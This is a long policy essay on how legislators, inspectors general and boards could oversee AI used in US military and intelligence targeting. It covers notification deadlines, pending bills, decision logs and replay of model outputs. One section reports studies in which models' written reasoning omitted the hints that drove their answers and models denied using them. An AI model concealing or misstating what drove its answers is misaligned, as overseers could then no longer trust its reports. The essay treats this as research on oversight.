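An agency can satisfy all four on paper with a policy, a data sheet, a test report and a monitoring plan. A reviewer without technical training may have to accept these documents. An engineer would ask whether the test images came from the region where the military is now using the tool, and how many test cases resembled the hard cases. The engineer would also ask about the threshold, the score above which the software flags something. Lowering it produces more targets, and usually more mistakes, without any change to the model or its test report.

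In *Full Statement of Miranda Bogen* (2024), Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board a similar list of questions to ask about AI that helps choose people for surveillance, watchlists or investigation. Bogen wanted the board to ask how far officials defer to the software, whether their training covers automation bias, and what data and tests the agency relied on. Bogen also wanted it to ask whether anyone audits the recommendations over time and whether the risk to people's rights is too great to use the system at all.

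Bogen accepts that an outside board may be unable to examine the inside of a model. The board can still check that the agency has done so, and study what the model's recommendations led to. Both are necessary, because a good overall test score doesn't guarantee that any particular output is right.

Legislators often ask good questions, but those questions need further work before they produce useful answers. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) covers what Congress should ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. More than 120 House Democrats had already written to Hegseth after the deadly bombing of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran, Common Dreams reported. They asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified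 the target's accuracy.

The department could answer the last part with a truthful "yes" that told Congress almost nothing. An officer might have "verified" the target by comparing it with fresh imagery, or by looking again at the picture that the software had used. A technologist on the committee's staff could break the question into requests like these:

| What Congress wants to know | Evidence to request | What the evidence could reveal |
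|---|---|---|
| Where did the target come from? | The first entry for those coordinates, with its date, author and any software version | Whether software proposed the site or planners already had it on file |
| What did the software show? | The output on the officer's screen, the score, the threshold and the dates of the source images | Whether the tool relied on old or ambiguous data |
| What did the officer check? | A log of the files the officer opened, with times | Whether the officer used any evidence independent of the software |
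| Should another safeguard have caught it? | The list of protected sites as it stood that day, and the result of any automatic comparison with it | Whether the school was missing from the list or someone overlooked a match |
| Was this an isolated failure? | A sample of other targets that the same staff verified, including some they rejected | Whether their checks usually caught errors |

The list works equally well if AI had no part in the strike, because the first row would show that. If the records exist, none of the requests requires a new law, and a committee majority could back them with a subpoena. The technologist contributes by knowing what to request and noticing when the reply covers only three of the five rows.

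A committee with expert staff can still fail to get evidence that a contractor holds. The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor proprietary AI systems. If it does not, the committee would have to seek the data from the company or insist that future contracts give such data to the government.

### Where the people could come from

Permanent technologists with security clearances would probably help overseers most. They can learn an agency's systems over several years and will remember what officials promised in the past. They are hard to recruit because AI companies pay much more than the government.

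The budget of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives a rough idea of what technical staff would cost. The board had $12.3 million and 25 staff in 2023, according to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, by Patel and Toomey. That is about $490,000 a person, including offices, secure systems and other overheads. At that rate, a team of ten technologists would cost $4.9 million a year, or about 3% of the Justice Department inspector general's $149 million budget. The intelligence agencies run programmes worth roughly $100 billion, and ten technologists for each of the 12 inspectors general who cover them would cost about $59 million.

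A shared pool of 20 people serving all 12 offices would be cheaper, at about $10 million, and would let a small office borrow a specialist it could never employ full time. The monthly meetings of 2024 suggest that the offices are willing to cooperate on AI. But the community-wide inspector general says that limited staffing, poor information sharing and a lack of binding rules often hold up joint work. The office has taken one practical step by sponsoring security badges for 41 people from partner agencies, since borrowed specialists need building access.

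Fellowships bring in technologists without creating permanent posts. TechCongress, a non-profit programme, has placed them in congressional offices since 2016, typically for about a year. Such a short term suits work on public hearings and draft laws better than oversight of secret programmes, because a fellow may spend much of the year waiting for a clearance, and the office loses what the fellow has learned when the term ends.

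GAO already has technical specialists. It set up a science and technology team in 2019, which has since grown to more than 100 people. These specialists would be more useful for overseeing the Pentagon, whose AI work GAO audited in 2026, than the intelligence agencies, where ODNI's rules limit GAO's access.

Congress could also revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995, when the office cost about $20 million a year. The Just Security article on congressional oversight recommends this, as many others have. A new office could give every committee impartial advice on, for example, which tasks a language model does reliably. But the old office studied technologies rather than individual government decisions, so a successor with the same role would not find out why an officer approved a particular target.

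The same article proposes that committees assign aides by subject instead of by agency, which would need no new money. Committees often have one aide cover everything an agency does, which is too much for anyone to master. An aide assigned to AI could follow it across all the agencies. The article also proposes looser oversight, in which committees would act more like a company's board and leave daily details to managers. That may suit a software project that keeps changing course, but it is much less suitable for reviewing a strike, where the details matter.

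For secret decisions, a small permanent technical team shared among inspectors general looks like the best value. Its members would have clearances and a legal right to records, and the team would cost very little compared with the programmes it examined. Each legislative committee would still need at least one technologist, if only to understand what the team told it.

### The case for a specialised board

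Patel and Toomey would put the expertise in a separate board. They wrote in 2024, just after the White House exempted national security systems from new safeguards for federal AI. Their model is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch whose members can see classified files on counterterrorism programmes. Its public reports revealed a good deal about the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records and about searches under Section 702.

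Patel and Toomey suggest that Congress either expand this board or create a new one. The board would oversee all national security AI, from the decision to deploy a system to any later changes, and could recommend that an agency stop using a system. All members would work full time, and their qualifications would include computer science and machine learning. Congress would state explicitly that they may see training data, tests and models. Each agency would have to name a senior official to tell the board about every existing or proposed system.

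Such a board would have advantages over scattered specialists. It could compare the same model across several agencies, which no single agency's inspector general can easily do. It could also choose its own subjects, so an independent board with technical staff could have spent 2024 testing whether intelligence tools were accurate, whatever Congress thought about the speed of adoption.

The existing board's record is less encouraging. It covers only counterterrorism, so it may miss AI in areas such as counterintelligence. Its chair is the only full-time member. At the end of 2023, one of its 25 staff was identified as a technologist. Between 2007 and 2024 it published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments, or about one publication every 17 months. It often lacked a quorum, and most members served about three years of a six-year term.

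Patel and Toomey treat these weaknesses as reasons for a bigger budget and full-time members, and they are probably right about most of them. But more money would not have prevented President Trump from removing the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, the same month he dismissed a number of inspectors general. The board was left with one member and no quorum, so it could no longer open new reviews or vote on reports. Two of the three removed members sued. A district judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July. One of the two who sued, Edward Felten, is a computer scientist and former White House deputy chief technology officer, the kind of expert Patel and Toomey wanted on such a board.

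## The view that overseers must be told sooner

Some people argue that overseers should hear about important uses of AI before those uses begin, or within days. An oversight body that first hears of a system after a year of use can do little about it, even with excellent technical staff. By then the agency has paid for the system, trained people on it and built routines around it, so anyone who objects is asking for an expensive change.

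### Why review the decision to deploy

An agency approves a system once and may then use it for thousands of decisions. At the imaginary agency with a million AI-assisted decisions a year and 50 model versions, it would take 2,000 full-time reviewers to read every file, but three or four to spend 100 hours on each version before the agency starts using it.

Whoever approves a deployment decides what the system is for, which data it may use, what score triggers a flag and who checks the output. A bad choice on any of these affects every later decision. For example, the FBI's systems used to include intercepted messages in searches by default, which kept causing accidental violations until the FBI reversed the setting. A reviewer who had questioned that setting before launch could have saved others from having to look for violations search by search.

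Legislators also have more leverage early on. Congress authorises spending every year, so a committee that hears of a planned targeting tool in time can ask for more tests, attach conditions to the money or refuse it. Senator Mark Kelly, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, says in his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* that Congress should "build in safeguards for the American people before problems arise".

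Officials do not always volunteer such information. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), five Republican senators complain about what Congress heard during Israel's war against Hamas. The Secretary of Defense reported pauses in weapons shipments to Israel, but the Director of National Intelligence reported no changes in intelligence support. Congress had required notification for military assistance but not for intelligence sharing. This is one party's account of the other's administration, but it suggests that officials report more when the law requires it.

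A legislator who knows about an activity may still be unable to do anything about it. Senators Wyden and Heinrich voted against the same bill because the committee would not debate certain classified activities that worried them. The chairman had ruled that Wyden's amendments on the subject missed the committee's deadline.

A more basic weakness of deployment review is that the system changes afterward. The supplier updates the model, or a commander starts using it in a new region. Overseers can infer little about the system in October from its approval in January unless the agency must also report such changes.

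### Deadlines in current US law

The main US notification deadlines depend on the kind of operation and the legal authority behind it, whether or not AI is involved. Title 10 of the U.S. Code governs the armed forces. Title 50 covers intelligence work, including covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role.

Covert action has the strictest rule, section 3093 of Title 50. The president must approve the operation in a written "finding" and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it starts, though the committees cannot veto it. In extraordinary circumstances the president may at first tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. A president who gives no advance notice must explain why and inform the committees "in a timely fashion",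 a period the law does not define.

The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, section 130f of Title 10, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber in writing within 48 hours after such an operation. These are mainly lethal or capture operations against particular people, so a raid to seize one militant leader would probably count, while a bombing campaign with thousands of targets might not require notice of each strike.

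Section 484 of Title 10 requires quarterly briefings on the military's offensive and significant defensive cyber operations in the previous quarter. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the 48-hour rule for raids and argues that a single briefing covering a whole quarter cannot reveal the approval of any particular autonomous system.

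The contrast is too sharp because it leaves out two other 48-hour rules. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". An operation qualifies if it targets a terrorist group or a country that US forces are not openly fighting, and if it carries a medium or high risk of problems such as side effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The Secretary of Defense can also treat other operations against such targets as sensitive. Section 396, *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, requires notice within 48 hours of the use of any cyber capability that a military department has approved as a weapon. Both sections exempt covert action, which has its own notification rules.

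Only some military cyber operations therefore go unreported until the quarterly briefing. They are mainly operations that used no approved cyber weapon and either carried only risks that planners rated low or took place in an openly acknowledged war.

### One operation, different committees

Suppose that on 10 January an AI agent enters the network of a foreign company that makes missile parts. The agent finds its own route through the network, corrupts the design files and finishes the same day. The technical steps are the same in every row below.

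| Legal basis | Who must hear about it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees, or at first only the Gang of Eight | Normally before 10 January |
| Military operation against a country that US forces are not fighting, with at least one risk rated medium or high | The defence committees | 12 January |
| Military operation in an acknowledged war, using an approved cyber weapon | The defence committees | 12 January |
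| Military operation with every risk rated low and no approved cyber weapon | The defence committees | A briefing between 1 April and 30 June |

In the last case, the committees would hear about the operation between 81 and 171 days after it ended. The executive also has some control over which row applies. The covert action law excludes "traditional military activity", and lawyers have long disputed where the line between the two falls. An official who wanted to avoid advance notice would have a reason to prefer the military route.

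These rules do not require anyone to tell the intelligence committees about the military versions, or the defence committees about the covert one. If both kinds of operation used the same faulty agent, each set of committees might see only half the evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes a similar problem in space, where barriers between secret Title 10 and Title 50 programmes "impede oversight".

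AI agents also expose two gaps in the 48-hour rules. The deadline under section 395 runs from the operation, but an agent may stay inside a network for six weeks, and the section does not specify whether the 48 hours start when officials launch the agent or when it finishes. A notice also does not have to mention AI, so a committee could learn about the sabotage without learning that software chose the route. The Secretary of Defense could settle both points without a new law, because the Secretary already writes the procedures for these notices. The Secretary must tell the committees 14 days before changing those procedures.

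### What the Senate bill would add

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) has two provisions under which Congress would learn more about AI, and sooner. Both began as amendments by Kelly. The committee approved the bill 14–3 on 20 May 2026.

Section 702 of the bill, which has nothing to do with Section 702 of FISA, deals with AI in intelligence that informs "targeting decisions with lethal effects". The Director of National Intelligence would have 60 days after enactment to review the agencies' policies, 90 days to review every workflow that uses AI for this purpose, and 180 days to report to the intelligence committees. The report would have to cover:

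- which AI tools the agencies use, and for which tasks;
- how much autonomy each tool has, and whether a person must review its output before an agency passes it on;
- how the agencies divide responsibility with the armed forces;
- whether users learn about a tool's limits, such as the date when its training data end.

The Director would also direct the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, to study how frontier models could introduce errors into targeting intelligence. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

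This would give the committees a useful list of tools already in use. But it is a single review, led by the head of the agencies under review, and the bill does not require it to report how often the tools have been wrong or require an outside check on its findings.

Section 705 is closer to true advance notice. The Director would send the intelligence committees a classified report within 90 days of enactment and every 180 days after that. Each report would cover every "novel use" of AI that any intelligence agency was considering for the following year. The Director would describe each proposed application, its risks and advantages, the planned safeguards, the tests already done and any still needed. The Director would also have to disclose whether the agencies had the resources for the remaining tests, which would give a committee something specific to act on. The reporting requirement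 would expire on 1 October 2032.

The bill has no exception for urgent or especially sensitive uses. But it has no waiting period either, and an agency could deploy a system without the committees' consent. A fast project could start before the committees receive any notice of it. Suppose the Director reports on 1 March, and an agency thinks of a new use on 2 March and starts it in June. The next report, due at the end of August, covers uses that agencies are still considering, so the agency could argue that the report need not include a tool already in service. A duty to report each high-impact use separately, say 30 days before it starts or under a 48-hour rule in emergencies, would close this gap.

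Agencies could also avoid reporting a use by deciding that it is not novel. Under the bill, a use counts as novel if it meets any one of these tests:

- it involves a capability, or combination of capabilities, that the agency has not already listed in its inventory of AI uses;
- it breaks a restriction in that inventory;
- the executive branch's own policies class it as "high-impact".

The executive controls all three, because it writes the inventory, the restrictions and the policies. If an agency has already listed "language models for summarising reports", its lawyers might decide that the entry covers summaries of the evidence against a proposed target. A new version of a model already listed might not count either, although a single version can cause a cluster of errors.

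Agencies can make this mistake in good faith. The FBI thought its unlogged filter only sorted results that users already had, so it would have had little reason to report the filter as a new kind of search. Congress could reduce the problem by tying the reporting duty to facts that are harder to dispute, such as an agency's first use of a system to support lethal force, a new source of personal data, or the removal of a human check.

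Broader reporting triggers would give committee staff more to read, and they already receive hundreds of reports and briefings a year. The same bill repeals some reporting requirements that the committee considers outdated or duplicative. The burden would depend on what counts as a use. If each of the 18 intelligence agencies reported 20 new uses every six months, the committees would receive 720 descriptions a year. Reading them at one working day each would take three or four full-time staff. But Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil within about four months, and spending even ten minutes on each would take 11 people a year. Full reports therefore make sense only for uses with serious consequences, and a searchable inventory could cover the rest.

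The section also applies only to intelligence agencies, so a targeting system that the armed forces built and ran themselves could fall outside it. Sections 703 and 706 of the bill deal with logs of AI agents' actions and labels on AI output.

### The House bill and what has become law

The House's version, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (H.R. 9624), dates from July 2026. In its summary, the House Intelligence Committee emphasises AI adoption, including a chief AI officer for the agencies and much more money for frontier models. The summary lists no counterpart to the Senate's targeting review or reports on novel uses.

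The House bill could still give overseers earlier warning through the budget. Its drafters complain that agencies leave a significant amount of spending out of the budget documents they send to Congress, according to the Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The bill would require agencies to include the full cost of each programme, project and activity. A committee that sees an unfamiliar item in the budget can ask what it buys, even if the agency does not consider it a novel use of AI.

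Neither bill had become law by 8 December 2026, when the House Armed Services Committee released a final defence bill (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence authorisation act. Neither chamber had yet passed the defence bill, and the two still seemed to disagree over which other legislation to combine with it. The Senate committee's wording may not survive these negotiations. In the previous year's round, the House's main proposals on open-source intelligence never reached the final act.

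### A 72-hour notice for autonomous cyber weapons

Malik and colleagues would require the government to tell a legislative committee with access to secrets within 72 hours of authorising certain deployments. The requirement would apply to systems that can start offensive cyber operations without a person approving each one, if those operations could affect civilian infrastructure. Defensive tools would be exempt.

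The notice would confirm that the government had established internally which unit deployed the system and who was in command, and that someone had assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. It would also identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee would eventually publish a redacted finding.

The change would matter most for long operations. A US notice under section 395 is due 48 hours after an operation, so the deadline of 72 hours after authorisation would come first whenever the operation ends more than a day after it is authorised. If an agent worked inside a network for six weeks, the committee could hear more than five weeks sooner, but it might hear about an hour-long attack a day later than it does now.

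A government could satisfy such a rule with a notice confirming only that it had done everything required. Malik and colleagues would therefore let the committee question, in closed session, the technical staff who carried out the internal review. They argue that a misleading summary is easy to write, but that several people will struggle to keep a false account consistent under repeated questioning. This is plausible, and the questions can be simple, such as which test results a reviewer had read and what would have made them refuse. But Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no direct test of the idea among committees that oversee secret work. The idea also depends on legislators asking questions, which they often have little political reason to do.

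The executive might also avoid the duty by never completing the internal review that triggers it. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this vulnerability and propose attaching the duty to the authorisation instead, which the government cannot skip if it wants to use the system.

### Laws that keep committees away from live operations

Malik and colleagues compared legislative bodies in six countries and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notice they propose today. Many of the laws that give legislators access to secrets exclude current operations. Canada is not one of the six, but Malik and colleagues use its law as a model for reform.

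| Country and body | What the law allows or excludes |
|---|---|
| United States: intelligence committees | The committees receive covert action findings, normally in advance |
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee may examine an operational matter if it and the prime minister agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| Australia: Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The committee may not review particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
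| France: parliamentary delegation on intelligence | The delegation may not receive information on ongoing operations or on the government's instructions about them |
| Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | The panel oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government may withhold some matters |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | The committee has no legal right to secret operational briefings |
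| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | A minister may block review of an ongoing operation if the review would harm national security, but must give reasons, and the block ends with the operation |

The general pattern is convincing, but "at most one" is too strict. Under section 2(3) of Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee may also consider an operational matter if the prime minister asks it to, or if it uses only information the government has volunteered. British ministers could therefore send such a notice today, although the committee could not insist on one. In the United States, the defence committees, which Malik and colleagues did not score, already receive notices about particular cyber operations after the operations end.

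The authors did the scoring without an independent second coder. To check it, they had three runs of a language model score the same 36 items. The runs agreed closely with each other (a Fleiss kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) and reached the same conclusion about the United States, but they matched the authors' scores exactly on only 53% of the items. Agreement between runs of one model is also weak evidence, because they may all misread a law in the same way. The runs agreed least on which bodies can compel evidence. The authors recorded no such power for Germany, which looks wrong because section 5 of the German panel's governing law lets the panel demand files and enter the services' premises.

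The historical evidence is even weaker. Malik and colleagues assert that no legislature has ever reviewed the authorisation of an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon acted. They cite three cases: Stuxnet, the US-Israeli sabotage program; NotPetya, Russian malware that caused about $10 billion in damage; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside US infrastructure. The Russian and Chinese cases reveal little about how a notice would work in a democracy. The claim that no congressional committee heard about Stuxnet in advance relies on a journalist's book. Briefings on covert action are secret, so the lack of a public record does not prove that no briefing took place.

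The table also leaves out overseers who are not legislators, such as Britain's judicial commissioners and the Dutch CTIVD. A country that does not trust its politicians with live operations could send the notice to a similar body instead.

Governments would probably object that notices could leak. Malik and colleagues reply that a notice would contain only confirmations, without the underlying evidence. But their design also requires a notice to describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects, which an enemy would want to know. A report on a new tool, like those in the Senate bill, is usually less dangerous because it doesn't have to name a target. Restricting a notice to a few leaders, as US law allows for covert action, also reduces the risk, but it may exclude the staff who could judge whether the system works.

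Canada's law suggests a reasonable compromise. Malik and colleagues would have a committee receive the authorisation record within 72 hours, but a minister who gives written reasons could postpone the committee's review until the operation ends. For AI agents, the law would also need a maximum delay, because an agent that monitors a foreign network may run for years and a minister could otherwise postpone the review for just as long.

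## The view that agencies must keep records a reviewer can reconstruct

A committee that must wait until an operation ends can still review it properly if the evidence survives. Some people therefore care less about how soon overseers hear of a decision than about what agencies must record when they make it.

Air accident investigators may take more than a year to explain a crash, but their findings are still useful because the flight recorders kept the details and other aircraft of the same type are still flying. Similarly, a targeting model that makes one bad nomination will make thousands more nominations, so a finding that arrives a year late can still prevent some bad ones.

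Record-keeping can also match the pace of AI-assisted targeting. No outsider could study 340 targets a day, but the software that nominates them can write a record for each one. Commanders don't have to wait for a review, and no description of a live operation has to leave the agency. Even records that nobody reads can help, because an officer who knows that an inspector may later see how long they spent on a file has a reason to spend longer.

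However, records don't help people harmed before a review begins. The agency under review also writes the records, so their value depends on what the law requires it to keep and whether anyone can detect changes to them.

### What a usable record contains

A log showing only that an officer approved a target at 14:05 is of little use. A reviewer needs at least nine items.

| Item | Why it matters |
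|---|---|
| Model and version | Lets the reviewer find other decisions by the same software |
| Instructions | Show what the user asked for, and any standing orders from the agency or supplier that shaped the answer |
| Data retrieved | Show what the model had to work with, and how old it was |
| Output | Preserves what the software produced before anyone changed it |
| Stated confidence | Lets the reviewer check whether high scores deserve trust |
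| Human edits | Separate the software's mistakes from people's |
| Time before approval | Shows whether a real check was possible |
| Approver | Identifies the person to question and the authority they had |
| Later outcome | Shows whether the decision was right |

The length of time a file was open is the easiest item in the record to misread. A long time proves little, because the officer may have left the file open over lunch, but a very short one can rule out a proper check. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI target recommendations they "cannot fully audit".

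The approver matters because, when software finds, ranks and describes a target, everyone involved can say that someone else made the decision. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that a named commander is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed.

### One nomination, with and without gaps

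Suppose an inspector general is examining a strike on a warehouse near a port. Version 4.2 of a targeting model nominated the building on 3 March, after an analyst instructed it to search for places storing drone parts. The model retrieved eleven intercepted calls and two satellite images, one from February and one taken 14 months earlier. It labelled the warehouse a probable drone storage site, with a confidence of 0.86, and flagged three of the calls as possibly referring to the building next door.

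The analyst, who had the file open for six minutes, deleted that last sentence. The commander, whose name is in the record, approved the strike after 50 seconds. Three weeks later, a damage assessment found that the warehouse had held furniture.

With all nine items, the inspector can see that the software produced a relevant warning and the analyst deleted it. If the agency had not kept the edits, the file would show a nomination with no warning. The inspector would probably blame the model, and the agency might spend months retraining it while the analyst kept deleting warnings.

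If the retrieved data were missing instead, the inspector could not tell whether the model had misread good images or correctly read outdated ones. The agency would need a better model in the first case and newer images in the second. Repeating the search would not show which fault occurred, because the database has changed since March.

Without the outcome, the inspector would not know that the strike was a mistake, and nobody could check the tool's confidence scores. If the tool gave 200 nominations scores between 0.85 and 0.90, about 175 should be correct. If follow-up showed that only 130 were, officers should stop relying on the scores. Outcomes are the hardest item to collect, because the rubble may never be inspected and the agency learns little about the targets that commanders rejected.

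### Running the decision again

A reviewer who has a good record of the decision can also run a replay test, giving the same model the same instructions and data to see what it does. The answer may differ from the original because language models usually pick each word partly at random, and turning that randomness off does not fully solve the problem.

A language model can give different answers to the same request even with its randomness turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by asking one model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and they got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes how the computer rounds its arithmetic. A tiny difference can change one word, and the rest of the text then diverges. When they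 used software that does the arithmetic the same way for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

An agency might accept that delay for targeting but not for office work. Where it does not accept the delay, a reviewer can repeat the replay many times. If the model nominates the warehouse in 95 of 100 runs, the original output was typical. If it does so in only 4, the strike rested on a rare output, which is a serious finding in itself. If it never does, the true rate is probably below 3%, and the reviewer should check whether the record is complete.

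Replay is most useful when the reviewer changes one thing at a time. If removing the 14-month-old image cuts the nominations from 95 in 100 to 20 in 100, the nominations depended heavily on that image. But replay cannot show what the analyst or commander would have done with a different output.

### Models that disappear and agents that keep moving

Replay requires the original model, but suppliers regularly update and retire their models. The obvious remedy is to keep a copy of each version's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its settings and the software around it.

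Storing old models costs little. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 50 versions would need 100 terabytes. At $23 a terabyte per month, a common list price for commercial cloud storage, that is about $28,000 a year. Even if classified storage costs ten times as much, the bill would be small for an intelligence agency. Keeping suitable computers available to run the old models would cost more.

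Security is a bigger concern, because a thief with the weights could run the model and study its weaknesses at leisure. U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require frontier AI contractors to report theft of weights within 72 hours. Suppliers may also refuse to hand over the weights, their most valuable property. A contract could instead require the supplier to keep a sealed copy on a secure government network for a fixed number of years.

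AI agents make replay harder because they act on systems that change in response. To repeat a run faithfully, a reviewer would need a copy of everything the agent touched. In most cases, agencies can realistically aim for a log of the input the agent received and the action it took at each step.

Those logs are long but don't take up much storage. If 100,000 agents each took 200 steps a day, and each step produced 20 kilobytes of text, they would generate 400 gigabytes a day, or 146 terabytes a year. Storing a year's worth would cost about $40,000 a year at the same commercial price. Drone video takes up far more space, so the log would normally point to the original footage, and the agency would have to exempt that footage from the usual deletion schedule.

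Governments have reason to be wary of keeping every record. CyberScoop reported that the White House had replaced the 2021 rules on federal cybersecurity logs, complaining that they required "retention of vast quantities of logging data without clear utility". That complaint is fair if nobody can search the logs, but it is a weaker reason to discard the records behind a lethal strike.

Classification keeps the evidence in separate places. In the warehouse case, the model might run on a secret network, the intercepts might be top secret, and the damage assessment might sit with a military command. If everything were in one file, a spy who obtained it could use it to identify the agency's sources. It is safer to leave each part where it is and give them all the same reference number, so that a reviewer with the right clearances can put them together.

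### Making changes detectable

An agency with a damaging log may be tempted to alter it. A tamper-evident log uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes completely if even one character does. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)

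Anyone who rewrites entry 500 therefore changes every fingerprint from 500 onward. The agency could still recalculate the whole chain, so it would send the latest fingerprint to the inspector general each day. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the entries. If the agency later produced a log that did not reproduce that fingerprint, the inspector general would know that someone had changed the log.

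This protects strongly against later editing at low cost, but it cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. The FBI's filter, for example, was never recorded, so the chain would have shown no break. A reviewer can catch some omissions by comparing separate systems, such as by checking the number of strikes in a command's reports against the number of nominations in the targeting log.

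### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agency could keep that text too. But several experiments show that the text can leave out the real cause of the answer, so a reviewer who reads it may not learn why the software chose the warehouse.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the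 hint tended to be longer, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

The researchers also trained a model in six settings that rewarded choosing a planted wrong answer. The model learned to choose that answer on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned this strategy less than 2% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), found a milder problem without planting any hints. They asked models pairs of opposite questions separately, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, with plausible reasoning each time. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

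Asking the model afterwards is not a safe substitute for keeping records. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden repeated the hint test and asked models directly about unusual content in the prompt. The models often denied relying on hints that had changed their answers, even when they were allowed to use them.

A model's written reasoning is a better record of how it reached its answer when the task is harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used more complicated clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through several steps to use a clue, those steps almost always appeared in its reasoning. Models can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but they have difficulty doing a long calculation without writing it down.

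An agent's plan for moving through a foreign network is more like the long calculation, so its written reasoning would probably reveal a good deal. Written reasoning would probably reveal less about a bias towards flagging young men, which is more like the simple hint. The percentages don't transfer to government systems, because most come from quiz questions and from models that suppliers have since replaced.

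If the model's reasoning mentions the old satellite image, a reviewer can infer that the model registered the image and can investigate further. The reviewer cannot infer that the stated reason was the real one, or that a factor had no effect because the reasoning left it out. Rerunning the decision without the image is a better test of whether the image affected it, whether or not the reasoning mentions the image. The agency should also record whether it saved the full reasoning or only a summary, because some suppliers have given customers only summaries.

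### What US law and policy already require

The Federal Records Act requires the head of every agency to make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of its decisions. Under the National Archives' regulations, those records must make possible "a proper scrutiny by the Congress". The Act also covers secret work, so an agency that kept no record of how it chose a target would have a weak legal defense under existing law.

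But the Act dates from 1950 and does not specify what an AI decision record must contain. Under the regulations, a draft or working file generally counts as a record only if its creator circulated it for official purposes and it adds to an understanding of the decision. A model's first draft that one analyst saw and corrected might not qualify. Agencies may also destroy "intermediary" material after they finish the final version, unless it provides evidence of decision-making. If someone deleted a warning from the model's original output, that output is plainly such evidence, but the agency is the first to judge whether it is. The Act also does not clearly require software to record how long an officer looked at a screen.

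Current public AI policy does not close these gaps. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It requires testing, holds commanders and agency heads accountable, and calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which includes the ability to monitor their actions and the results. Its public text does not explicitly require agencies to log individual decisions. The memorandum also ordered a governance policy with "implementation and reporting requirements" and a classified annex, both due by 3 September, and either could contain a logging requirement.

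One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its purpose is to stop suppliers from interfering with military systems, but it would also help reviewers, because an agency that approves each change should know which version it was using on a given day. The clause does not require the agency to keep a copy of the old version.

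The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's policy, National Security Memorandum 25. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy group EPIC, says that the old policy came with a framework of concrete steps for protecting rights, and that its replacement gives agencies little idea how to protect them. The public text supports that criticism, at least on record-keeping.

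The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is of limited help because it governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and much targeting software only makes recommendations to people. The June memorandum ordered an update to that directive too.

### Labels and agent rules in the Senate intelligence bill

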